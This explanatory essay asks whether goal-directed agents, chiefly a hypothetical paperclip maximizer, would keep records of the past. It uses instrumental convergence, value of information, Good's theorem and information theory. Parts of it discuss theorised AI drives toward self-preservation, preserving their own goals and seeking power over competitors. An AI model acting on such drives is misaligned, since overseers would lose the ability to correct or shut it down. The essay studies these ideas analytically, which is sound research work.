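# Why agents may keep records of the past even when their goals have nothing to do with it

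## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. The claim is that such an agent may have reason to keep records of earlier events even when its goal has nothing to do with history, because the records may help it later and it may be unable to recover them after erasing them. Here, a record is anything existing now that carries information about an earlier state of the world, such as a file, a memory, a fossil or a dent in a car door.

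Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the web forum LessWrong, set out the claim there in January 2010, during a dispute over whether an advanced artificial intelligence with inhuman goals would leave any trace of humanity.

### Goals, means and expected utility

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, described an intelligent system as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. This description applies whatever the goal is, and whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds beliefs to the definition, describing an artificial agent as one that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. Beliefs matter here because a record usually helps an agent by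 correcting them.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who takes the car keys to drive to a supermarket a mile away for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the shopper no longer has a reason to take the keys. Similarly, a paperclip-making agent that kept records for instrumental reasons would discard them if they stopped being useful.

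Agents seldom know for certain what an action will bring. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty tells them to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of an action's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. The best choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on which is better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the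 walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose that being encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking free and dry 8. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home.

Keeping a record is much like carrying an umbrella. Both are small, certain burdens taken on in case of a need that may never arise. No general principle can settle whether to take on either one without estimates of how large the burden is, how likely the need is, and how much the record or umbrella would help.

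The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Tarsney traces it to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The example is deliberately silly. A paperclip maximizer has no nostalgia or scholarly curiosity, so any reason it has to keep a record of the past must be instrumental. Writers usually treat it as an expected utility maximizer. Tarsney assumes this of agents in general, but calls the assumption substantive and doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimized agent must fit it. The assumption concerns how an agent pursues its goals and leaves open what those goals are.

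### Instrumental convergence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some things about an agent are predictable even when it has such an odd goal. His thesis, which he called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. Certain things would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, and Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He was thinking mainly of a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, because a more capable agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

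Bostrom discussed five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. Under the third, he wrote that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" because information, like better reasoning, improves decisions. Records of the past are one kind of information, so the claim about record-keeping is a special case of instrumental convergence, though Bostrom did not list it separately. He added that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that one that must use resources to store and process information may prefer to know less.

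Tyler's comments date from 2010, two years before Bostrom's paper. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) had already argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. Tyler's description of record-keeping as a "common drive" of intelligent agents looks like an extension of that list. In the lecture, Omohundro said that even a central drive can be overridden. An agent will normally protect its own goals, but it might delete part of their stored description if storing it took up a lot of resources and the agent did not expect to need that part. Such an agent would also be willing to delete records of the past for the same reasons.

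### Tyler's argument

In a LessWrong post called "Advice for AI makers", Stuart Armstrong asked for advice to pass on to a friend who was about to start AI programming and was unlikely to be talked out of it. Commenters came to discuss Yudkowsky's thesis in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". If that inheritance is lost, the likely result is a universe full of paperclips or something equally pointless. The lost values would not return, because no agent would be left that wanted them back. One commenter told Tyler that the real worry was that many different events could break the inheritance, and the first break would be permanent.

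Tyler was not persuaded. He expected a fair amount of what people now pass on, morals included, to survive, since civilization seemed to be getting better at keeping records. More and more of it, he added, would survive mainly in history books and museums. When others objected that a paperclip maximizer would build no museums, he defended the prediction in a string of short comments. Put in order, they make this argument:

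1. Records of the past help an agent to predict the future, and so to choose its actions well.
2. Information, once lost, is gone for good.
3. Information that has no use now might become useful later.
4. Later tools may be able to read from an object what present tools cannot, but only if the object still exists.
5. Therefore a wide range of agents, including many that care only about paperclips, will keep records of the past.

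Tyler's example is a paperclip maximizer that may someday meet rivals from elsewhere in the universe, who may destroy it and all its paperclips. By studying the history of its own evolution, the agent could learn something about what forms such aliens might take, which might help it survive the meeting. He thought that worth "a few museums". The example is speculative, but it shows how an agent that doesn't value the past for its own sake could still have a reason to keep old records, because better predictions could lead to more paperclips.

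Each step can fail separately. If a record is of no use to an agent that does not care about the past, the argument fails at the first step. Whether a loss is permanent is partly a matter of physics and information theory, since it depends on whether anyone can recover the lost information from what remains. If a record may be useful later, we need to know how an agent's uncertainty about the future should change its choice between keeping and erasing it. Tyler's point about tools raises the questions of why data that is useless today should become useful with better instruments, and whether the agent must keep the original data when a good summary might serve. The conclusion needs some limit on how much an agent should keep, and a further argument is needed to get from "records" to a record of humanity that would do people any good.

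The four premises also leave out what the agent gives up to keep a record. They cover only what it stands to gain, but an expected utility maximizer decides based on the difference between the two.

### A museum made of potential paperclips

The first objection came from another commenter, who wrote that an intelligence that cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe would build no museum, because it could turn the same resources into paperclips. The commenter compared such an agent to a computer running a two-line program that loops forever. The computer will not stop because the program is stupid, even if a second program can prove that the first is an endless loop.

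The point about resources is more serious than the loop comparison. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who expects a paperclip maximizer to come to value history for its own sake, but Tyler was proposing history as a means. An agent that never questions its goal of making paperclips will still build factories and mines to achieve it, so the comparison has no bearing on his proposal.

Tarsney represents an agent's position by the set of gambles that its future choices leave open. If keeping a record took no resources, an agent that kept it could do everything that an agent without it could do, including erasing it a moment later, so no final goal would give a reason to erase it now. But a museum takes up matter that could have been made into wire for paperclips, so keeping it opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every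 pair of options an agent might face. Keeping a resource-intensive archive and making slightly more paperclips may well be two options that can be ranked only by looking at the details of the case.

Tyler replied that the objection left out how far ahead the agent looks. He agreed that a paperclip maximizer with too short a look-ahead "won't bother to remember its history" and will take its paperclips at once. With a longer look-ahead, he said, it will remember, because most intelligent agents need the past to predict the future. He also argued that a far-sighted paperclip maximizer should put off making paperclips until it had secured the universe against competitors. Keeping records would then be one of many investments that leave it with fewer paperclips early on.

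This reply holds in some cases but not others, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an archive uses material that could make 1,000 paperclips, and has a one in ten thousand chance of someday saving a billion. The expected gain is 100,000 paperclips, so an agent that counts the whole future should keep the archive. An agent that counts only this year's output would lose 1,000 paperclips by keeping it, so it melts the archive down. An agent that discounts later paperclips falls somewhere between the two. So far Tyler is right. But if the chance is only one in ten million, the expected gain falls to 100 paperclips, and even an agent that counts the whole future should melt the archive down. When the payoff is distant, Tyler's conclusion requires an agent that looks far ahead, but this is not sufficient. A weaker form of the objection remains, which is that the expected benefit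 of keeping the archive may not make up for the paperclips given up.

Another participant pointed out that the answer also depends on what the agent maximizes. In the board game Othello, a player might choose between an 80% chance of winning 60–0 and a 90% chance of winning 33–31. A player who wants the most pieces on average takes the first option, while one who only wants to win takes the second. The participant compared the second player to a paperclip maker whose priority is avoiding annihilation. Such an agent would presumably devote more resources to records that work as insurance. Someone replied that LessWrong's convention was to make utility proportional to the number of paperclips. The figures above follow that convention.

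Part of the dispute was only about the word "museum". Critics said that museums store data inefficiently and that the word suggests visitors. Tyler meant only a place that holds objects of historical interest, and he expected libraries and other means to hold some of the information. Bostrom later made the same distinction between goals and the means of achieving them for convergent goals in general. He said that one can predict that an agent will pursue these goals, but not the particular actions it will take.

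### How much Tyler claimed

Tyler's wording is more careful than the version his critics attacked. He spoke of "a wide range of agents", not all agents, and told his opponents to specify which paperclip-loving agents they meant, "because some of them will" build museums. He also claimed only that some information would survive. When a critic accused him of looking for reasons why even a paperclip maximizer would preserve everything that people value, he answered that he did not believe it would, and that "things are constantly being lost".

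The critic's second objection was to Tyler's method, and these qualifiers do not answer it. The critic held that one should take the agent's place, look for the most efficient way to make paperclips, and accept record-keeping only if it is part of that way. That is what maximizing expected utility means. Tyler's premises give a reason for keeping records but do not compare it with the reasons for doing something else.

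Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar gap in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. Showing that something would help with many goals doesn't show that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This gap matters for Tyler's fifth line, which moves from "would help" to "will keep". A pure paperclip maximizer has no scruples, so it would give up a useful record only if keeping it took too many resources. An agent with several final goals might erase one for other reasons, as a doctor might destroy old patient files to protect the patients' privacy.

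Thorstad mainly argues that the leading arguments do not establish a much stronger claim, that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A paperclip maximizer would satisfy Tyler's claim even if it melted down everything except one archive that took few resources to keep.

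## Why would a record be worth anything to an agent that does not care about the past?

Tyler's first premise was that records of the past help an agent choose its actions well. Decision theorists measure that help by the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding with a piece of information than without it. This value is measured in units of the agent's own goal, so a record of old floods can be worth a definite number of paperclips to an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

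### The flood log

Suppose a paperclip maximizer has to build a factory either on low ground or on a hill. A factory on the low ground will make 100 clips if the site stays dry and none if it floods. A factory on the hill will make 70 either way. The agent puts the chance of a flood at 0.4. A former owner left a log of water levels that the agent could use to work out for certain whether the low site will flood.

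Without the log, the agent expects 0.6 × 100 = 60 clips from the low ground and 70 from the hill, so it builds on the hill and gets 70. With the log, it builds on the low ground if the log points to a dry site and on the hill if it points to a flood, so it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 clips. The log is worth 18 clips, and the agent should keep it if doing so uses less than 18 clips' worth of material.

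The log is worth this much only because it might change where the agent builds. If the hill factory made 100 clips, the agent would build there whatever the log showed, so the log would be worth nothing.

A flawed log can still be valuable. Suppose the keeper missed one flood in four but never recorded a flood that did not happen. With probability 0.3, the log shows a flood and the agent builds on the hill. Otherwise, the chance of a dry site rises to six in seven, and the agent builds on the low ground. The agent gets 100 clips with probability 0.6, 70 with probability 0.3, and none with probability 0.1, when a missed flood leads it to build in the wrong place. The expected total is 81 clips, so the log is worth 11 clips despite its errors.

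If the keeper missed three floods in four, a clean log would raise the chance of a dry site only to two in three. The low ground would then yield about 67 clips on average, still less than the hill. The log contains information about the site, but it is worth nothing for this decision because the agent would build on the hill whatever the log showed. Most records of the past are probably like this for most decisions, which is one reason Tyler's critics had a point about museums.

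### Good's theorem

The log did not have a negative value in any of these cases. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information never has a negative value. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof on two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

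The proof takes a few lines. Let $K$ stand for a possible state of the world, $A$ for an action, and $e$ for a possible reading of the record. An agent that decides without the record can expect

$$V_0=\max_A \sum_K P(K)\,U(A,K)$$

and an agent that reads the record first can expect

$$V_1=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_A \sum_K P(K\mid e)\,U(A,K).$$

Call the best action without the record $A^*$. After any reading the agent can still take $A^*$, so the best action after that reading is at least as good as $A^*$. Averaging over the readings gives

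$$V_1\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\sum_K P(K\mid e)\,U(A^*,K)\;=\;\sum_K P(K)\,U(A^*,K)\;=\;V_0.$$

The first equality holds because the agent's probabilities after each reading, averaged over all the readings it might get, equal its current probabilities. The inequality is strict if some possible reading would make another action better than $A^*$.

The agent can always ignore the record and do what it would have done anyway. The proof does not depend on what $U$ measures, so it applies equally to an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants to write history.

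Real records seldom make anything certain, because ink smudges and witnesses misremember. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the agent learns no definite fact from the record, as long as it regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning. This means that if it were told its later probability for a flood would be 0.7, it would adopt 0.7 now.

"Free" is a strong condition, since storing and searching records takes resources. Even a free record can do harm if the theorem's other assumptions fail, and several of the cases below depend on such failures.

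### Other uses for a record

The flood log is valuable because it improves a prediction about the world. An agent can also use records to find its own errors. Suppose it has built on ten low sites, giving each a 0.4 chance of flooding, and seven of them have flooded. If the forecasts were sound and the sites independent, seven or more would flood only about one time in eighteen, so the agent has some reason to recheck its model. If it had erased the old forecasts, it would know that seven sites had flooded but not that it had expected four.

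Records of how other agents behaved help an agent predict what they will do. If a wire supplier delivered late in eight of the last ten wet seasons, a paperclip maker should order early before the next one. Tyler's example of studying one's own evolution to prepare for aliens is a weaker use of this kind, because the agent would have to infer the history of strangers from its own.

Some records are useful even when the agent learns nothing from them. An agent that remembers paying for its wire learns nothing from the receipt, but the receipt may stop the supplier from charging twice. Good's theorem doesn't cover this benefit, because it comes from a change in the supplier's beliefs rather than the agent's. The benefit also depends on whether the supplier can rule out a forgery, so a signed original could be more useful here than a perfect private memory.

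Finally, an agent might store a description of its goal so that it can check that later changes to itself have not altered that goal. The best support for this comes from *Instrumental Divergence*, where Gallow considers what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as drawn at random. In one case, the agent can either keep its desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. The three possible outcomes are that it keeps its desires and gets $a$, keeps them and gets $b$, or changes them and gets $a$. If the agent's liking for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that it keeps its desires is two in three.

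Gallow's result is about preserving desires, and storing a description of them is only one way to do that. The description helps if the agent consults it before adopting a change, for example by comparing it with the goal of a successor it is about to build. Once the agent's goal has changed, the agent wants the new goal, and reading the old description gives it no reason to go back.

### How many goals would favour keeping a record?

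Good's theorem is about one agent with a given goal, while Tyler's conclusion is about a wide range of agents. Tarsney connects the two by looking at the gambles open to an agent, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

Without the log, the factory builder has two basic gambles: a certain 70 clips, or 100 clips with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. It can also toss a coin to choose between them. With the log, it has four plans: build on the hill regardless of the log, build on the low ground regardless of the log, follow the log, or do the opposite. The first two plans reproduce the old gambles, and the other two are new. Tarsney shows that free information never shrinks the set of gambles available to an agent, because the agent can keep any gamble it already had by acting the same way whatever it learns.

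The new gambles can help agents with opposite goals. Without the log, a paperclip minimizer that has to build one of the two factories chooses the low ground and expects 60 clips. With the log, it does the opposite of what the maximizer would do, building on the hill if the low site will stay dry and on the low ground if it will flood, and expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 0 = 42. So the log lowers the minimizer's expected output by 18 clips, the same amount by which it raises the maximizer's. An agent that wants exactly 70 clips gains nothing, because the hill already guarantees them.

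Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random in a way that favours no outcome over another. If one choice leaves open every gamble that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to take the first. It is almost certain to do so only when the larger set of gambles extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that every agent with any preferences at all finds something better there. Free information need not add any gambles, let alone extend the set in every direction, so in general a random agent is at least as likely to keep a free record as to erase it, which is a weak form of convergence. Keeping the flood log does add gambles, so a random agent is more likely than not to keep it.

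It is less clear whether an agent will keep a record when doing so means giving something up. An example adapted from Tarsney's proof that no convergent goal ranks every pair of options shows why. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has room for either an archive or a machine. The archive would let it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The machine would let it raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome except one should keep the archive, which guarantees success, while the machine gives it five chances in six. If the agent wants only one of the four outcomes, it should take the machine, which gives it a chance of a half, compared with a third from the archive. We cannot tell which the agent will choose without knowing how many of the outcomes would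 satisfy it.

Gallow is more sceptical, and lets agents care about how an outcome comes about. On this view, making 70 clips while owning a log is a different outcome from making 70 clips without one, and an agent might prefer either. So an agent can no longer be sure that it loses nothing by keeping a record and ignoring it. Gallow proves that, in a single choice between any two acts with different expected consequences, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either.

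But the agent chooses whether to keep the log before it chooses where to build, and Gallow also finds that random agents lean towards acts that leave them more choices later. Keeping the log is such an act, because the agent can then pick its favourite site separately for each reading, while an agent that erases the log must pick one site for both. If the agent's liking for each possible result is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, it will keep the log roughly 57% of the time. This bias is small, and a modest drawback to storing the log could cancel it. Gallow finds two other biases, towards preserving desires and towards acts that leave less to chance, but no general bias towards resources, technology or better thinking.

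None of this affects the paperclip maximizer. We know its goal, and it doesn't care whether it owns a log, so the original proof applies unchanged. Gallow's result matters for Tyler's claim about agents in general, but only if their goals might include preferences about owning a log.

Gallow, like Thorstad, separates what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. The gap is often smaller for records, because someone has already made the record and the agent only has to leave it intact and give up the space it occupies.

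Thorstad attacks arguments that count goals or options, in particular a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, if one act leads to more options than another, it is at least as likely to be the best act under most ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can wander through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If that is absurd, as Thorstad thinks, then the number of states a choice leaves open is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent will do.

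A log of random coin tosses likewise adds an enormous number of possible plans, since the agent could build on the hill after one sequence and on the low ground after another. But none of those plans is better than tossing a coin when it is time to build. Tarsney's measure handles this case correctly, because it counts gambles and already includes every random mixture of them.

Thorstad's other main objection, which does apply to Tarsney's result, is that we learn little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what most rearrangements of those values would favour. Thorstad would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Some rearrangement of Thorstad's values would favour robbery, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that Thorstad isn't a robber. Training shapes an artificial agent's goals too, so they are unlikely to be random. To predict whether a particular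 system will keep a particular record, we have to estimate its goal and do the same kind of calculation as for the flood log.

### When other agents know about the record

The proof of Good's theorem assumes that having the information changes nothing except the agent's beliefs. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. More commonly, the assumption fails because other agents may act differently once they know what an agent knows. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler quotes the game theorist Martin Osborne, who points out that a player in a game may be worse off for being better informed if the other players know it.

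Suppose, for example, that the agent already owns a factory on the low ground and cannot move it. The factory will make 100 clips if the site stays dry and none if it floods, for an expected 60. A neighbour could run it more efficiently and make 120 clips if it stays dry, for an expected 72. If neither knows whether the site will flood, the agent can sell the factory for 66 clips and both expect to gain 6.

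Now suppose the neighbour knows that the agent has the log. The agent will not sell for less than 100 clips if the log points to a dry site, but will sell at any price if it points to a flood. If the neighbour offered less than 100, it would therefore get the factory only when a flood was coming. If it offered 100 or more, it would pay more than the 72 clips that the factory is worth to it on average. So the neighbour makes no offer, and the agent is left with an expected 60 clips, 6 fewer than if the log had never existed.

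Promising to ignore the log does not help the agent, because the neighbour cannot check that it keeps the promise. The agent could burn the log unread while the neighbour watches, and then sell the factory for 66 clips. It could also share the log. If both of them read it and split the gain evenly, the factory sells for 110 clips when the site is dry and for nothing when it will flood, an average of 0.6 × 110 = 66 clips. In this example the agent loses only because it can read the log and the neighbour cannot.

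A rival might also steal the record. If a rival with a copy of the log could leave the factory builder with 90 fewer clips, a one-in-five chance of theft would cancel the 18 clips the log was worth. At any higher chance, the factory builder should destroy the log. For the same reason, embassies destroy their files before an enemy army arrives.

According to Wheeler, Bayesians commonly reply that apparent exceptions to Good's theorem always involve a hidden cost of learning. The reply fits these cases well enough, since one can count the lost sale or the risk of theft as part of the cost of having the log, which means the log was never free. But this saves the theorem by making it apply less often, and an agent surrounded by others has to work out that cost before it can decide what to keep.

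In a stranger case, from Gallow, a paperclip agent faces a predictor that has analysed its program and is never wrong. The agent will soon choose whether to hand over one clip. If the predictor foresaw that it would, the predictor has already given it 100 clips. Before choosing, the agent can give up 90 clips to avoid learning the prediction.

Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the clip, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the clip gives it no further evidence about the 100, so it will refuse. An infallible predictor will have foreseen this, and the agent will end up with nothing. If it pays not to learn the prediction, it ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 clips. An agent that takes its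 own future choices as given will therefore pay 90 clips to avoid free information. Gallow notes that the same points apply to an agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an act would cause.

A better plan is to keep the 90 clips, learn the prediction and hand over the single clip anyway, for a total of 99. An agent that can commit to a plan in advance has no reason to avoid the information.

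### Agents that refuse free evidence

Some decision rules reject free evidence even when no other agent is involved. Lara Buchak argued this in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). Evidence may mislead, and for some agents the possible gain does not outweigh that risk.

In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain the rule that Buchak defends. To value an act, the agent starts from its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, giving each one less weight than its probability. In their main example, the weight is the probability squared, so a 0.9 chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.81.

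Take the log that misses one flood in four. It gives the agent a 0.9 chance of at least 70 clips and a 0.6 chance of 30 more. On Buchak's rule, with squared probabilities, reading it is worth

$$0.9^2\times 70+0.6^2\times 30=56.7+10.8=67.5,$$

which is less than the 70 clips the agent gets by building on the hill without looking. An expected utility maximizer would value the same log at 11 clips. The cautious agent would rather not have it, because it knows that after a clean reading it would build on the low ground and might lose everything. It would still want a perfect log, which cannot mislead it and which raises its risk-weighted value from 70 to 80.8.

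This result does not depend on squaring. Campbell-Moore and Salow consider a lottery of 100 tickets in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000 and the rest pay $1,000. Many people would rather have a certain $1,000 than a ticket. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch, preferring a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Anyone with both preferences will, in one of the two choices, want to avoid learning whether the ticket is among the first eleven. So Good's theorem fails in any decision theory that permits both preferences. As with Gallow's predictor, the problem disappears if the agent can commit to a plan, because it can then read the record and ignore it.

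Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld have studied other agents that would give something up to stay ignorant, including agents that use a range of probabilities where they lack a single one. Suppose such an agent judges each act by its worst expected result across the range. It has an unread record of a fair coin toss and no idea how likely a distant mine is to contain iron. It can take 40 clips for certain, or a bet that yields 100 clips if the coin landed heads and there is iron, or tails and there is none. Before the agent reads the record, the bet has an even chance of winning however likely the iron is, so the agent values it at 50 clips and takes it. After reading "heads", it wins only if there is iron, and the lowest probability of that in its range is zero, so it takes the 40. The same happens after "tails". The agent would therefore give up as many as 10 clips to leave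 the record unread.

How much these exceptions matter for Tyler's claim depends on which agents exist. A paperclip maximizer in the usual sense maximizes expected utility with definite probabilities, so neither Buchak's rule nor a range of probabilities applies to it. Its own reliability is a more serious concern, because Good's proof assumes that the agent is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly when it reads the record and then choose the best action. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that an agent that is unsure how it will revise its beliefs can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. If the factory builder expects to misread every dry reading as a flood and every flood reading as dry, and cannot correct for this, it should build on the hill without opening the log, because acting on the reversed readings would give it an expected 42 clips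 instead of 70.

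## Can lost information be recovered?

Tyler's second premise was that lost information cannot be recovered. A theorem supports this premise when information about an event reaches an agent by a single route. But most events leave traces by many routes, so whether erasing a record destroys information depends on which other traces survive.

### Mutual information

The value of a record in paperclips depends on what its owner wants and can do. To ask how much of the past a record preserves, we need a measure that leaves the owner out. Mutual information is how many bits one variable reveals about another, on average, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. For variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

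$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that both $X=x$ and $Y=y$. If the variables are independent, this equals $p(x)\,p(y)$, so every logarithm is zero and knowing one variable gives no information about the other.

A note recording the result of a fair coin toss holds 1 bit of information about the toss if the writer never makes a mistake. If the writer gets it wrong one time in ten, the two matching combinations of toss and note each have probability 0.45, and the two mismatched ones each have probability 0.05. The mutual information is then 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate destroys almost half the information because the reader can't tell which notes are wrong.

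The amount of information in a flood log, measured in bits, is different from the log's value. The perfect log holds 0.97 bits about whether the low site will flood and is worth 18 clips. The log that missed one flood in four holds 0.56 bits and is worth 11 clips. The log that missed three in four is worth nothing, though it still holds 0.14 bits.

### Why processing cannot add information

Imagine that a clerk copies the flood log and the original then burns. Call the history of floods $D$, the log $P$ and the copy $E$. The clerk worked only from the log, so for anyone who knows what was in the log, the floods themselves give no further help in predicting what is in the copy. The data processing inequality is the theorem that, in such a chain,

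$$I(D;E)\le I(D;P).$$

No processing of data can add information about the source of the data. To see why, count what the log and the copy together reveal about the floods in two ways:

$$I(D;P)+I(D;E\mid P)=I(D;E)+I(D;P\mid E).$$

Someone who has read the log learns nothing more from the copy, so the left side is just the information in the log. The right side is the information in the copy plus whatever more someone who has read the copy would learn from the log, which is zero or more. So the copy holds at most as much information as the log.

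The clerk can tidy the handwriting, correct the sums and translate the log into French, but if the keeper left a flood out of the log, the clerk cannot recover it from there. A clever reader may learn more from the copy than a dull one, but the theorem limits what any reader can learn from a copy or a summary.

The theorem assumes that the clerk learns about the floods only from the log. If the clerk lived by the river and remembered a flood that the keeper had missed, the copy could record more about the floods than the log does.

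### How quickly the past fades

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, apply the inequality to learning about the past from the present. In a chain where each state depends only on the one before, the present never holds more information about an earlier state than about a later one. They combine this with the Markov chain convergence theorem, which applies when the chain follows fixed probabilities, can get from any state to any other, and may stay where it is at any step. In such a chain, the mutual information between the present and a past state falls exponentially towards zero as the time between them grows.

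A system with two states can show how quickly information about the starting state is lost. The system starts in either state with equal probability and flips to the other with probability 0.1 at each step. After $n$ steps, the probability that it is not in its starting state is $(1-0.8^n)/2$.

| Steps | Chance that the state differs from the start | Bits about the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
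| 5 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

After the first few steps, each further step preserves about 64% of the remaining information. An observer who sees the system after ten steps can guess its starting state correctly 55% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss.

Other systems lose information about their past at different speeds, and Sober and Steel compare five evolutionary processes. They use a model of a population of fixed size in which each member has trait A or trait B, and at every moment one member copies itself and one dies. Today every member has trait A. To measure how strongly this favours the hypothesis that many members had A long ago over the hypothesis that only a few did, Sober and Steel divide the probability of today's observation under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. A ratio near 1 means that the observation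 hardly favours either hypothesis.

Without mutation, this ratio settles at a fixed value as the past gets more distant. If neither trait had an advantage and the population only drifted, the ratio for a past with $i$ members against one with $j$ is $i/j$, which is 19 for 95 members out of 100 against 5. If selection acted on the trait, the ratio is $(1-c^i)/(1-c^j)$, where $c$ is below 1 if selection favoured A and above 1 if it opposed A. For the same two pasts, the ratio is about 2.4 when $c=0.9$ and about 14,000 when $c=1.1$.

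Selection for A would have led the population to A from a wide range of starting points, so its reaching A is weak evidence about where it started. Selection against A would almost certainly have eliminated the trait if only five members had it. In the other two processes, fitness depends on how common a trait is. Selection for the majority trait preserves more information than drift does, and selection for the minority trait preserves less, at least when the smaller of the two numbers is under half the population. The ranking still holds if there is a little mutation and the time is long but finite. Sober and Steel connect this ranking with Darwin's remark that adaptive features are almost useless for tracing descent. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins help anything that swims, so sharing them is poor evidence of a common ancestor.

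The same reasoning should apply to an agent that keeps improving itself. If it replaces every part with the best available design, it will end up in much the same form whatever design it started with. So the more thoroughly Tyler's paperclip maximizer had optimized itself, the less it could learn about its own evolution by examining itself, and the more it would need records made while it was changing.

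### Do the laws of physics keep everything?

Fundamental physics, however, seems to suggest that the present preserves all information about the past. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and could calculate the past as easily as the future. Sober and Steel note that determinism isn't enough for this, because two different pasts might lead to the same present. The laws must also be one-to-one, so that each present has only one possible past. Classical mechanics has this property, and so does quantum theory's equation for an isolated system. If the whole world works like this, the ash, smoke, heat and light from a burned logbook still determine every word that was in it.

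That is consistent with the data processing inequality, which allows the amount of information to stay the same. But it barely helps an agent that wants to read the log, because the words now depend on the exact joint state of an enormous number of particles, and a rough measurement of some of them reveals almost nothing. Some of the light has also escaped into space, and the agent can't catch up with it.

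*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Hutter, 2024) shows how reversible laws can coexist with one-way records. Its toy model has reversible dynamics and a special starting condition. Hutter then coarse-grains the model, treating detailed states that look alike on a larger scale as the same state. At that scale, the model contains records of the past but none of the future. An agent that can observe the world only at a coarse scale will likewise find that information disappears, even if the full microscopic state preserves it all. Tyler's premise is therefore safest as a claim about what an agent can gather, since it may well be false about the universe.

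### Scattered traces

A more practical reason for doubt is that events usually leave more than one trace. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, uses the example of a baseball that breaks a window. A few suitably scattered fragments of glass are enough to work out that the window broke, and many different sets of fragments would do equally well. The philosopher David Lewis called this the asymmetry of overdetermination. Later events are usually far more than enough to establish that an earlier one happened, while earlier events are seldom more than enough to cause a later one.

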